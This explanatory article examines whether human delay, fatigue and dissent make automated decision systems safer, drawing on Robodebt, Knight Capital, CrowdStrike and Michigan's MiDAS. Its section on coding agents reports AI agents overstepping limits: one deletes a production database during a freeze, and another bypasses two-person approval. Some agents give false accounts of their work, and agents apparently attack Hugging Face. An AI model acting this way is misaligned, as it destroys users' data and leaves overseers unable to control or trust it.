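# Human brakes on automated action: whether delay, fatigue and dissent make automated decision systems safer

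## What are human brakes on automated action?

A human brake is any human trait or organisational step that slows, limits or stops an action, intentionally or not. People who carry out or approve decisions need time, get tired and sometimes object. An automated decision system is software that uses fixed rules or a learned model to decide about a case or an action, and often carries out the decision. Such software has none of these human traits unless its builders add a substitute. Safety engineers, lawyers and military analysts disagree about the effects of replacing people with these systems. Some consider human slowness and stubbornness safeguards, while others think human oversight often provides little protection in practice.

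### A debt letter

A letter demanding repayment of a welfare benefit is one example. Once a year, the tax office sends the benefits agency each claimant's total earnings. A clerk compares the total with what the claimant reported. If there is a gap, the clerk pulls the file, works out the overpayment and drafts a letter, which a supervisor signs. After some weeks without a response, the agency starts deducting money from the claimant's payments.

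A mistake in that chain has several chances to be caught before it harms the claimant. The file may sit in a tray for two weeks, and in that time the employer may send corrected figures. The clerk goes home at five, so a rule misread in the morning affects at most one day's letters before someone has a night to think about it. The clerk may also notice that the claimant worked for only three months of the year, and refuse to send a letter that treats her as if she had worked for twelve.

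Now software does the work. It matches the two records overnight, calculates the debt, prints the letter and schedules the deductions. Cases no longer wait in a tray, work no longer stops at the end of the day, and there is no longer a person who might refuse. Australia's welfare agency made roughly this change in the scheme that became known as Robodebt.

In this example, delay is the time between the data and the effect on the claimant. Fatigue is the limit on how much work a person can do before slowing down or stopping. It caps the number of letters, but it also means a person reads the fiftieth file of the day less well than the first. Psychologists call the decline in detecting rare signals over the course of a watch "vigilance decrement". Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering many approval requests.

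Dissent is a person's objection or refusal, and its effect depends on what powers that person has. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the control of advanced AI, defines control as the capacity of an identifiable person to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. A clerk who can only mention a doubt about a file to a colleague has the first of these powers and perhaps the second. The paper's model for the others is the cord on a Toyota assembly line. Any worker can pull it to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for doing so.

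Each of these brakes can also delay or prevent correct actions. If a wrong demand sits in a tray for two weeks, so does a correct refund, and a clerk who refuses to act may have misread the rules. A brake therefore reduces wrongful action (doing what one should not do) at the risk of more wrongful inaction (failing to do what one should).

### Incidental and deliberate brakes

The tray is an incidental brake. It exists because a clerk needs time to handle a file, and nobody put it there to protect claimants. The supervisor's signature and a statutory waiting period are deliberate brakes.

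Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, drew a very similar distinction for privacy law. He calls a barrier that someone designed, such as a fence around a piece of land, an explicit structural constraint. A latent constraint arises from the money and effort an action takes and the limits of current technology. For years people kept much of their anonymity because gathering and combining scattered records about them took too much work, so no legislature needed to forbid it. A new technology that reduces this work can suddenly remove the protection without anyone repealing a law. Policymakers may not notice until it is gone, because they never wrote it down as a protection.

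Likewise, a project team in the benefits office that lists the existing safeguards before automating will include the signature but probably leave out the tray. Surden advises looking for such hidden constraints early and asking whether each one deserves an explicit replacement. He adds that latent constraints block harmless and even useful conduct along with harmful conduct, so a replacement can be narrower than the original. For instance, an agency could hold back only letters that demand more than a certain sum.

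A deliberate brake can also use a person only to slow the system down. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions, calls this a "friction" role. Its example is high-frequency trading, in which programs trade faster than any person could. A regulator could slow it down by requiring a person to approve each trade, and that person would not need to be a better trader than the program.

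### Where the person stands, and how much slack there is

Two arrangements come up often in this field. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses this division for weapons and adds a human out of the loop, who cannot observe the system and correct it in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes on-the-loop supervision as including the ability to deactivate the system, so a person who can only watch does not qualify. Usage varies. Crootof and her co-authors count many on-the-loop supervisors as "in the loop", and they include people who merely rubber-stamp decisions, because lawmakers tend to write about them that way.

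A supervisor who signs every debt letter is "in the loop". A supervisor who watches the outgoing letters on a screen and can press a button to halt the print run is "on the loop". How useful the button is depends on how quickly she can notice a problem, identify it and act. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car whose designers expect the driver to grab the wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic, which he calls "the illusion of control".

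Even with plenty of time, the supervisor may go along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to take a missing warning as reassurance, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, she may assume a file is sound because the system hasn't flagged it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) report in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective paper that draws on earlier experiments, that users often accept incorrect AI recommendations and that adding explanations does not reliably prevent this. They suggest that each uneventful day slightly increases people's reliance on the system, and that severe failures are too rare to reverse the increase.

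Slack between steps matters as much as the person's position. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, used the term tight coupling for processes whose steps follow so closely that there is no slack in which to intervene. According to AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, such a process must finish within a certain period once it starts. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* gives a university as an example of loose coupling because it can delay or retract a mistaken decision. According to the same article, the buffers in tightly coupled systems are "designed-in, deliberate", whereas loosely coupled systems also have incidental buffers that happen to be available.

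Perrow held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and too complex for anyone to foresee how their parts will interact. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think this too pessimistic because coupling is largely a design choice. Their main example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and spaced aircraft far enough apart that a controller's mistake can usually be corrected before it endangers anyone. The slack this creates makes the system somewhat less efficient. The old benefits office had slack by luck, and the overnight software removes it, so anyone who wants it back has to design it in.

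### How much harm before someone stops it

A simple account of the harm an error does has four terms:

H = r × p × h × T

Here r is the number of actions per day, p the share of them that are harmful, h the average harm per harmful action, and T the time to stop, measured from the first harmful action until someone halts the system. Delay and fatigue lower r, but fatigue can also raise p. A clerk who refuses a bad letter lowers p, and one who also tells the supervisor why may shorten T.

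The formula assumes that r and p stay constant until the stop, that harms add up, and that nobody reverses any of them. Real cases break all of these assumptions to some degree. The agency can refund a wrongly deducted payment, though the refund may come too late for a tenant who has already missed the rent. The number of possible actions can also be limited. Scharre's concept of a weapon's damage potential, the closest published concept to this formula, includes hazard, speed and time to corrective action, but also the amount of ammunition on board, which caps the total damage. For an automated letter run, the cap is the number of people on file. When h is enormous, as with a single missile fired at a passenger aircraft, T hardly matters because the first action is already a disaster, so only a brake that works before that action helps.

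This example uses invented numbers for the two offices and counts wrong letters, so h is 1. The clerks send 50 letters a day, get 5% wrong, and notice the problem after 20 days. The software sends 10,000 a day and gets only 2% wrong, and someone notices the problem after 5 days.

| | Letters a day | Share wrong | Days | Letters sent | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks, until the stop | 50 | 5% | 20 | 1,000 | 50 |
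| Software, until the stop | 10,000 | 2% | 5 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Clerks, sending all 50,000 | 50 | 5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

The usual argument for slowness is that the software does twenty times the damage even though it is more accurate and somebody catches its error four times sooner.

The bottom row shows that if all 50,000 letters had to go out anyway, clerks working at their usual error rate would have got 2,500 wrong and taken 1,000 working days, while people with real debts or refunds waited. The software does better per letter. So slowness protects people only if the extra letters were not needed, or if it lets someone stop the error sooner.

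"Sooner" here must mean after fewer letters, regardless of how much time has passed. The clerks' problem came to light after 1,000 letters and the software's after 50,000. If the clerks' errors had one cause, such as a misread rule, and the office fixed it on day 20, they could go on to reach 50,000 letters with only the 50 errors they had already made. The figure of 2,500 applies to errors whose cause is never fixed, such as slips of attention.

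Working slowly reduces the harm from an error when there is a lag between the wrong action and the halt, and that lag stays the same however fast the work is done. Suppose the first complaint takes ten days to come back through the post and the agency halts everything that day. By then the clerks have sent 25 wrong letters and the software 2,000. If an alarm instead goes off as soon as 20 wrong letters have gone out, with no lag, both offices send 20. The clerks take eight days to send them and the software a tenth of a day, but the harm is the same.

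### Why software repeats a mistake

The offices also differ in how their errors are distributed, which a single figure for p doesn't show. Software applies the same instructions to every case, so a bad rule causes errors in the same kinds of case every time. A program that spreads a year's earnings evenly over twelve months will be right about people with steady jobs but wrong about nearly everyone with seasonal work. The error rate could then be 2% across all the letters but close to 100% for fruit pickers.

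Clerks make less uniform mistakes than identical programs do. One forgets about seasonal work, another remembers it from having done it, and a third applies the rule correctly until tiring late in the afternoon. Their errors affect different claimants in different ways, and when two clerks disagree about the same file, the supervisor has a reason to look at it. Identical programs make the same errors, so the supervisor gets no such signal. Scharre warns that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every weapon of the same type. He describes eight F-22 fighter jets whose computers failed when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, whereas eight pilots would have been unlikely to make the same mistake at the same point.

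Human errors can also be uniform, since clerks who learned from the same faulty manual will repeat its error as consistently as any program. Dependence between checkers is the degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely. A reviewer who sees only the screen that misled the first clerk adds less protection than one with independent information. Uniform errors are easier to correct once someone has found them, however, because the agency can fix one rule and search its database for everyone the rule affected. It would have to reread the files to find the clerks' scattered errors.

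People and machines may also fail on different cases, which is a reason to pair them. In an experiment that Scharre describes, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) produced images that an image classifier labelled as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. The images looked like static or wavy lines to people, so anyone glancing at them would have noticed the errors.

### Two opposed claims

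One side of the dispute holds that removing people removes safeguards. Scharre argues this about weapons. A person who authorises each engagement creates a break before the next, which keeps one failure from leading to many, much as a circuit breaker on a stock exchange interrupts a fall in prices. Without that person, a faulty weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. People can also disregard an order that makes no sense, such as a radio message to attack their own side. Scharre grants that operators make mistakes and that a person in the loop will not prevent every failure, but he claims that the person limits how far a failure goes.

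The other side holds that people are a weak safeguard, and that relying on them can make things worse. Crootof and colleagues say regulators go wrong when they assume that, because people and machines are better at different things, a combination must have the strengths of both. The handover between the two can itself fail. In sixteen crashes that the US road safety regulator identified, Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, leaving the driver responsible but without time to react. Kasneci and Kasneci make a similar complaint about offices, where human review can continue in name after reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to do it properly.

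Both claims can be true of the same supervisor. A supervisor who signs everything still limits the agency to the number of letters she can sign in a day. This lowers r without changing p, which a timer could do more cheaply. The case for keeping her rather than using a timer depends on whether she catches bad letters that the software would have sent, or gets a bad run stopped earlier than a complaint or an automatic alarm would.

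## How quickly can an automated error spread before someone stops it?

The time to stop in the previous section's formula is the sum of three delays, for noticing the problem, understanding it well enough to choose a remedy, and carrying the remedy out:

T = T_notice + T_understand + T_halt

T_notice runs from the first harmful action until a person or an alarm detects the problem. T_understand runs from then until someone decides what to do, and T_halt runs from that decision until the harmful actions end. A supervisor in the benefits office who finds the printers producing thousands of letters overnight could switch them off at once and look for the faulty rule in the morning, which would keep T_understand close to zero. If she left the printers running while she looked for the rule, T_understand could easily be the longest of the three.

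### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, because the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges kept trading after the orders were complete. These facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Trading programs had already disrupted the whole US market within minutes in the flash crash of 2010.

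The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders ("parent" orders) into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight had rewritten part of it for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors that began that day. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To start the new function, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Any server without the new code therefore still started Power Peg when it received a flagged order.

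Knight installed the new code on the eight SMARS servers a few at a time, starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The staged installation gave no protection because orders that would use the code only began to arrive on 1 August.

Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending child orders for as long as it ran.

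Knight received a warning at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails about some orders for early trading. The emails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30 the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so T_notice was very short. But the positions were collecting in an account that held unmatched trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the limits on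 each account.

This account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. No person could have enforced the limit by watching a screen, and Knight had not connected the limit to any system that would block further orders.

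The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old Power Peg code on those servers too, and incoming orders then triggered the same fault there.

Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem. They could have disconnected SMARS first and investigated afterwards, but the SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting would also have delayed genuine customer orders, and SMARS normally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The harm from that delay would have been small compared with the loss, but the team had no reliable running figure for the loss.

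Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. But the SEC's order doesn't give minute-by-minute losses, and there is good reason to doubt that they were even, because Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

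A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each share Knight buys raises the price by the same small amount, and the price falls back once the buying ends. The hundredth share then costs Knight twice as much extra as the fiftieth, so the total loss grows with the square of the number of shares. If Knight buys at a steady pace, the loss after t minutes, in millions of dollars, is

L(t) = 460 × (t / 45)²

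| Stop after | Loss if it built up evenly | Loss if it grew with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $6 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

The failed repair would also have shifted losses towards the end. But Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, so trading may have been fastest in the first minutes. The loss would not have been final when SMARS stopped, because Knight still had to sell the shares at whatever price it could get. Still, stopping SMARS after five minutes would probably have saved most of the money, and under either assumption in the table it would have saved about nine-tenths or more.

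### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon to companies and governments. Falcon's sensor runs on customers' computers, partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends the sensors small files that describe new kinds of attack to look for.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released an update file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Windows computers that received the file crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 devices for every minute the file was available. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed procedures and some emergency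 call centres stopped working.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template, introduced in February, that listed 21 input fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20. In the tests, and in the first files released for the template, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed to read a value for it. The new file required a specific match in that field. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had approved the file because it also expected 21 inputs.

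The review gives times only for the release and the withdrawal, so it does not show how much of the 78 minutes went to noticing the problem, understanding it and halting it. To stop the spread, CrowdStrike's engineers only had to identify the file behind the crashes and restore the previous version. They did not need to know about the 21st field. The full technical explanation followed on 6 August, 18 days after the release.

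Knight's team had also gone back to an earlier version, with the opposite result, because the earlier code contained a broken function that the new orders would trigger. CrowdStrike's previous file had been running on customers' machines without trouble. Going back can quickly stop an error that the team doesn't yet understand, but only if the old version is safe under present conditions, and a team in a hurry may not know whether it is.

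Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. A machine that crashed each time it started might not stay online long enough to download the good version. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart an affected machine first, in case the download succeeded. If it crashed again, someone had to start it in Windows Safe Mode and delete the faulty file. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key.

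CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of the previous week's level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages cover all of its Windows sensors, including those that never crashed. CrowdStrike stopped the error in 78 minutes, but reaching 97% took nearly six days.

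The formula in the previous section treats h, the harm per action, as fixed. For CrowdStrike it depended on how long each machine stayed down, so a better estimate of the harm is

H = N × D

where N is the number of machines that crashed and D the average time each was out of use. A faster withdrawal would have reduced N, while faster repairs reduced D. Sending the file to 8.5 million machines took CrowdStrike hardly more work than sending it to one, but manual repair takes work on every machine. If each had needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours.

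### Coding agents that destroy data

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands on a user's computer or servers. In July 2025, one made by the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, which held the live data his business used. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recount in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that this happened during a freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

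The agent reported the deletion only after it was complete. The founder then noticed and understood it almost immediately, but it was too late to stop it. As with the missile in the previous section, a shorter T would not have helped.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They analysed the consequences in 207 of these, which included both actual incidents and attacks demonstrated by security researchers. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the report made the timing clear. Yet 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved losses that nobody could fully recover, such as personal files without a backup or work not yet saved to a version history.

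The 83% is probably too high for coding agents in general, because people who never notice a missing file don't report it. The agents were also a poor source of warnings. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% they gave false accounts of what had happened, including invented test results. The Replit agent's prompt admission of its error was therefore unusual.

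Whether a loss is permanent often depends on what the user did beforehand. Zhong and colleagues classed 31% of the cases as easy to recover from, for example by restoring an earlier version of the code, and another 29% as recoverable with substantial effort. Backing up files reduces the harm per action, roughly as fast repair did for CrowdStrike's customers, but doesn't change the error rate or how quickly someone stops the error.

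AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

### Would a person in the path have seen the fault?

A second technician at Knight could easily have found the missed server. Seven servers had the new code and one did not, and comparing them required no knowledge of trading. The SEC concluded that a written rule requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the event. The emails were harder to interpret, because "Power Peg disabled" would seem strange only to someone who knew that Knight had stopped using the function nine years earlier. Still, 97 such messages in an hour and a half might have prompted a question.

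A person who had to approve each child order would probably have approved them all, because the average trade was for about 100 shares, which looks ordinary. The only way to see the fault was to add up the child orders and compare the total with what the customer asked for, which a program could have done far more quickly than a person. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were full, but SMARS never received this information.

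This approver would still have saved Knight by being slow. At one order every ten seconds, she would have let through 270 in 45 minutes, losing about $31,000 at the average loss per trade. Crootof and colleagues describe this as a "friction" role. Requiring her approval would also have ended SMARS as a business, because nobody can route 1% of US share trading by hand.

Knight had people watching that morning, and they saw the positions growing. But they had no rule requiring them to disconnect, and their attempt to repair the system spread the fault to more servers. The Knight case is therefore much clearer evidence for having a person check the installation than for having one watch the trading.

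With the coding agents, whether an approval step would have stopped the error depends on what the request would have shown. If Replit's agent had needed the founder's consent to delete the production database during a freeze, the request would have been hard to mistake for a harmless one. Other requests show much less. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a software project containing a malicious component. The user approves what looks like an ordinary build command, and the component copies the user's login key in the background. An attentive user would probably approve this command as readily as a tired one.

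Human approval also has to be a step the agent cannot bypass. Wang and colleagues cite a published report about Kiro, an Amazon coding agent that was working on a bug with an engineer's elevated access rights. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, a safeguard many people would recommend. But according to the report, the access rights let Kiro bypass that approval, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about thirteen hours.

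CrowdStrike's file is the clearest example of a fault that a human approver would probably have missed. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a U.S. House hearing in September 2024 that the company released 10 to 12 such files every day. This one had tested as clean, and staff had followed the normal process. When a congressman asked whether an AI or an individual had decided to launch the update, Meyers said that AI was not responsible.

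An approver would have seen a clean test result and known that four earlier files for the same template had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike gives both as reasons it trusted the release. Nothing in the file was obviously wrong. To find the fault, she would have had to open the sensor's code and count the inputs, and she would have had little reason to do that for one routine file among a dozen that day. Her approval would have depended almost entirely on the checking program that had already failed to detect the fault.

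Having people install the file slowly would have helped more than having them approve it. If technicians had loaded it onto machines one at a time, they would have seen the first few crash and stopped, even if they knew nothing about the 21st field. CrowdStrike could have gained much of the same benefit by sending the file to a small group of machines first. If that group had been 1% of the machines affected, the file would have crashed 85,000 computers in the same 78 minutes. The company instead sent the file to all customers in one session, and it adopted gradual release for these files after the outage.

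Delaying the files also leaves computers exposed to the new attacks the files are meant to counter. Meyers told the U.S. House of Representatives that threats sometimes change "minute by minute". CrowdStrike now lets customers delay the files on sensitive systems, but he warned that those systems lack the latest information about threats while they wait.

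## What happened when software took over case decisions from people?

For years before Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, compared claimants' reported earnings with tax records and found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so most likely to involve an overpayment and left the rest because each case took too much work. These figures come from *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the report of an investigation Glenn led as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about federal agencies.

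The officer first asked the claimant for payslips. If they did not arrive, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. The officer could spread the annual total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department warned in its guideline that averaging could give a wrong result for anyone who had worked part of the year or earned varying amounts.

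Robodebt made income averaging the standard method whenever a claimant didn't supply complete fortnightly figures. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, found that this use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office usually has only an annual total from each employer and the dates of employment. Robodebt divided that total by the number of fortnights between those dates and compared the result with what the claimant had reported.

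Here is an example with simplified, invented benefit rules. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $100 without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for every dollar above that, so the benefit reaches zero at earnings of $1,100. Between those two points, the benefit b for earnings of y dollars is

b = 500 − 0.5 × (y − 100)

A kitchen worker has shifts in 13 fortnights of the year, earning $2,000 in each, and no shifts in the other 13. She claims the benefit only when she has no work, and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that she worked there all year and earned $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

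| | Real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in a fortnight without shifts | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due for that fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment for that fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Robodebt could add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the demand to $6,435. She received $6,500 in benefits and was entitled to all of it.

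Averaging can also favour the claimant. Someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next is due $500 and then $450, but averaged earnings of $100 would entitle them to $500 both times. The large false debts arise when a person earns too much in some fortnights to receive any benefit. Extra earnings in those fortnights can't reduce the benefit below zero, but averaging moves part of that income into fortnights when the person earned little or nothing.

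Glenn found that some debts were too high and others too low. He asked the department how many of each were likely, and it replied that it had done no modelling.

### The checks that disappeared

Staff began using the new method by hand in July 2015, a year before the software did. They worked through 100,000 discrepancies without contacting employers, and averaged the tax data when a claimant didn't respond or gave an incomplete answer. The software, called the Online Compliance Intervention, started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and went into full use that September.

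It sent each person a letter giving them 21 days to confirm their income online. Until January 2017 the letter didn't include a phone number. If the person still hadn't gone online after a reminder, the software averaged the income, calculated the debt and sent the demand.

Claimants now had to prove that they did not owe the money. Some cases went back to 2010–11, although the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. The department could still legally require employers to hand over payroll records, but it had stopped doing so. Claimants had no such power, and some former employers had closed.

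A person who answered truthfully could still be billed for a debt they did not owe. Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who accepted the tax office's annual figure online because it was correct. The system then averaged that figure and billed him $3,777.43. After he supplied more detail, the debt fell to zero.

The department's 2015 pilot gave a good indication of how often it would rely on tax data. Only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those chose to use the tax office's figures, so about 80% of the pilot cases would have rested on those figures. The department could not tell from an annual total which of these people had a steady wage.

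The software also lacked knowledge an officer could easily use. If a claimant had reported a job at "Maccas" and the tax record said "MacDonalds", the system could fail to match the two. During the year of manual averaging, everyone who responded had at least spoken to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the figures. Glenn thought the project team had overlooked the importance of that conversation.

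The department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, an average of 15,000 a week. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Officers had previously taken a year to handle that many cases.

Critics at the time quoted a 20% error rate for the debts, the share of people who turned out to owe nothing after the department contacted them. Glenn objected that the share had been similar under the manual process, between 17% and 26% in the years he cites. He was right about the comparison, but the 20% figure counts only people who explained the discrepancy. It does not measure how many of those who did not respond, the people most at risk, received a false debt.

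In five of the complaints Glenn investigated, reassessment cut the combined debt from $16,211 to $1,210, a fall of 93%. He chose them as illustrations, so the percentage can't be applied to the whole scheme. Human review did not always help. In one of the five cases, a compliance officer looked at the evidence from a woman who had left her job in November, wrongly decided she had worked all year, and confirmed a debt of $5,874.53 that later fell to zero.

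### The objections, and why the scheme kept running

Government lawyers had identified the main problem before the scheme began. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, received internal advice that using averaged income to calculate entitlements might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, according to Royal Commission findings reproduced in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The anti-corruption commission itself found that a general manager in the department running the scheme had intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the proposal.

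Staff objected too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director in the compliance branch who raised the lack of testing in 2014. In 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told the department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. She retired that July. Macdonald also reports that other public servants felt silenced and that some left.

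Taylor could detect and challenge the problem, but she could not stop the system. Under the old process, an officer who doubted a debt could at least get the payroll records before raising it. The online system raised debts without needing an officer to agree. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating those debts and notifying people of them, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

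The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 could have stopped the scheme. By then the public had heavily criticized it, and the department had paused the system to make improvements. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the Royal Commission, she failed to mention the 2014 advice at a meeting and was later involved in falsely claiming that the advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017, the Ombudsman's report concluded that the debts were accurate based on the information available to the department, and the scheme then resumed.

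Glenn concentrated on whether claimants could understand and use the system, and the department made both easier. It put a phone number in the letters, accepted bank statements, sent disputed cases to an officer and paused debt collection during internal reviews. These changes helped people who responded, but the software kept averaging the income of those who didn't. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations, while the unlawful rule was still in use.

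A claimant who appealed with payslips could get her own debt reduced, but the agency kept applying the same calculation to other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency bring tribunal decisions with wider legal significance to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended that the agency consult front-line staff properly, and that managers review and respond to what those staff reported.

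In September 2019 the Commonwealth Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law, and the scheme ended that November. Someone had noticed the problem before the first harmful action, but stopping it took more than four years.

### Redress and changes to the law

By the end of the Robodebt scheme, the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It had collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them (InDaily, *‘Freight train of misery’*, 2023). The government cancelled the debts and promised refunds. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, after evidence from the Royal Commission led claimants to reopen their class action.

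In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. It referred neither of the two for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

Changes to the law have been slower. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. In April, an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that neither the framework nor the audit body existed. It also described a current government programme in which a reviewer who disagrees with an automated decision can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again.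 Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms improve protection of individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' allegations that MiDAS treated a missed ten-day deadline as grounds for a fraud finding, and that it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks. The alleged averaging is almost the same mistake as Robodebt's. Michigan's penalties were much harsher, since the state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the overpayment.

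In 2015 the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone, and it then reviewed the old ones. By the end of the review in 2017, it had reversed about 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings made by software alone and about 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had taken some part. Press accounts often give a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage of the review.

The agency did not assign cases to people or software at random, so the comparison does not show that human involvement halved the error rate. Software was more likely to decide a case alone when the claimant never answered the questionnaire, and an unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud. Staff may have seen more cases in which the claimant had replied and given them evidence to judge. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at the screen.

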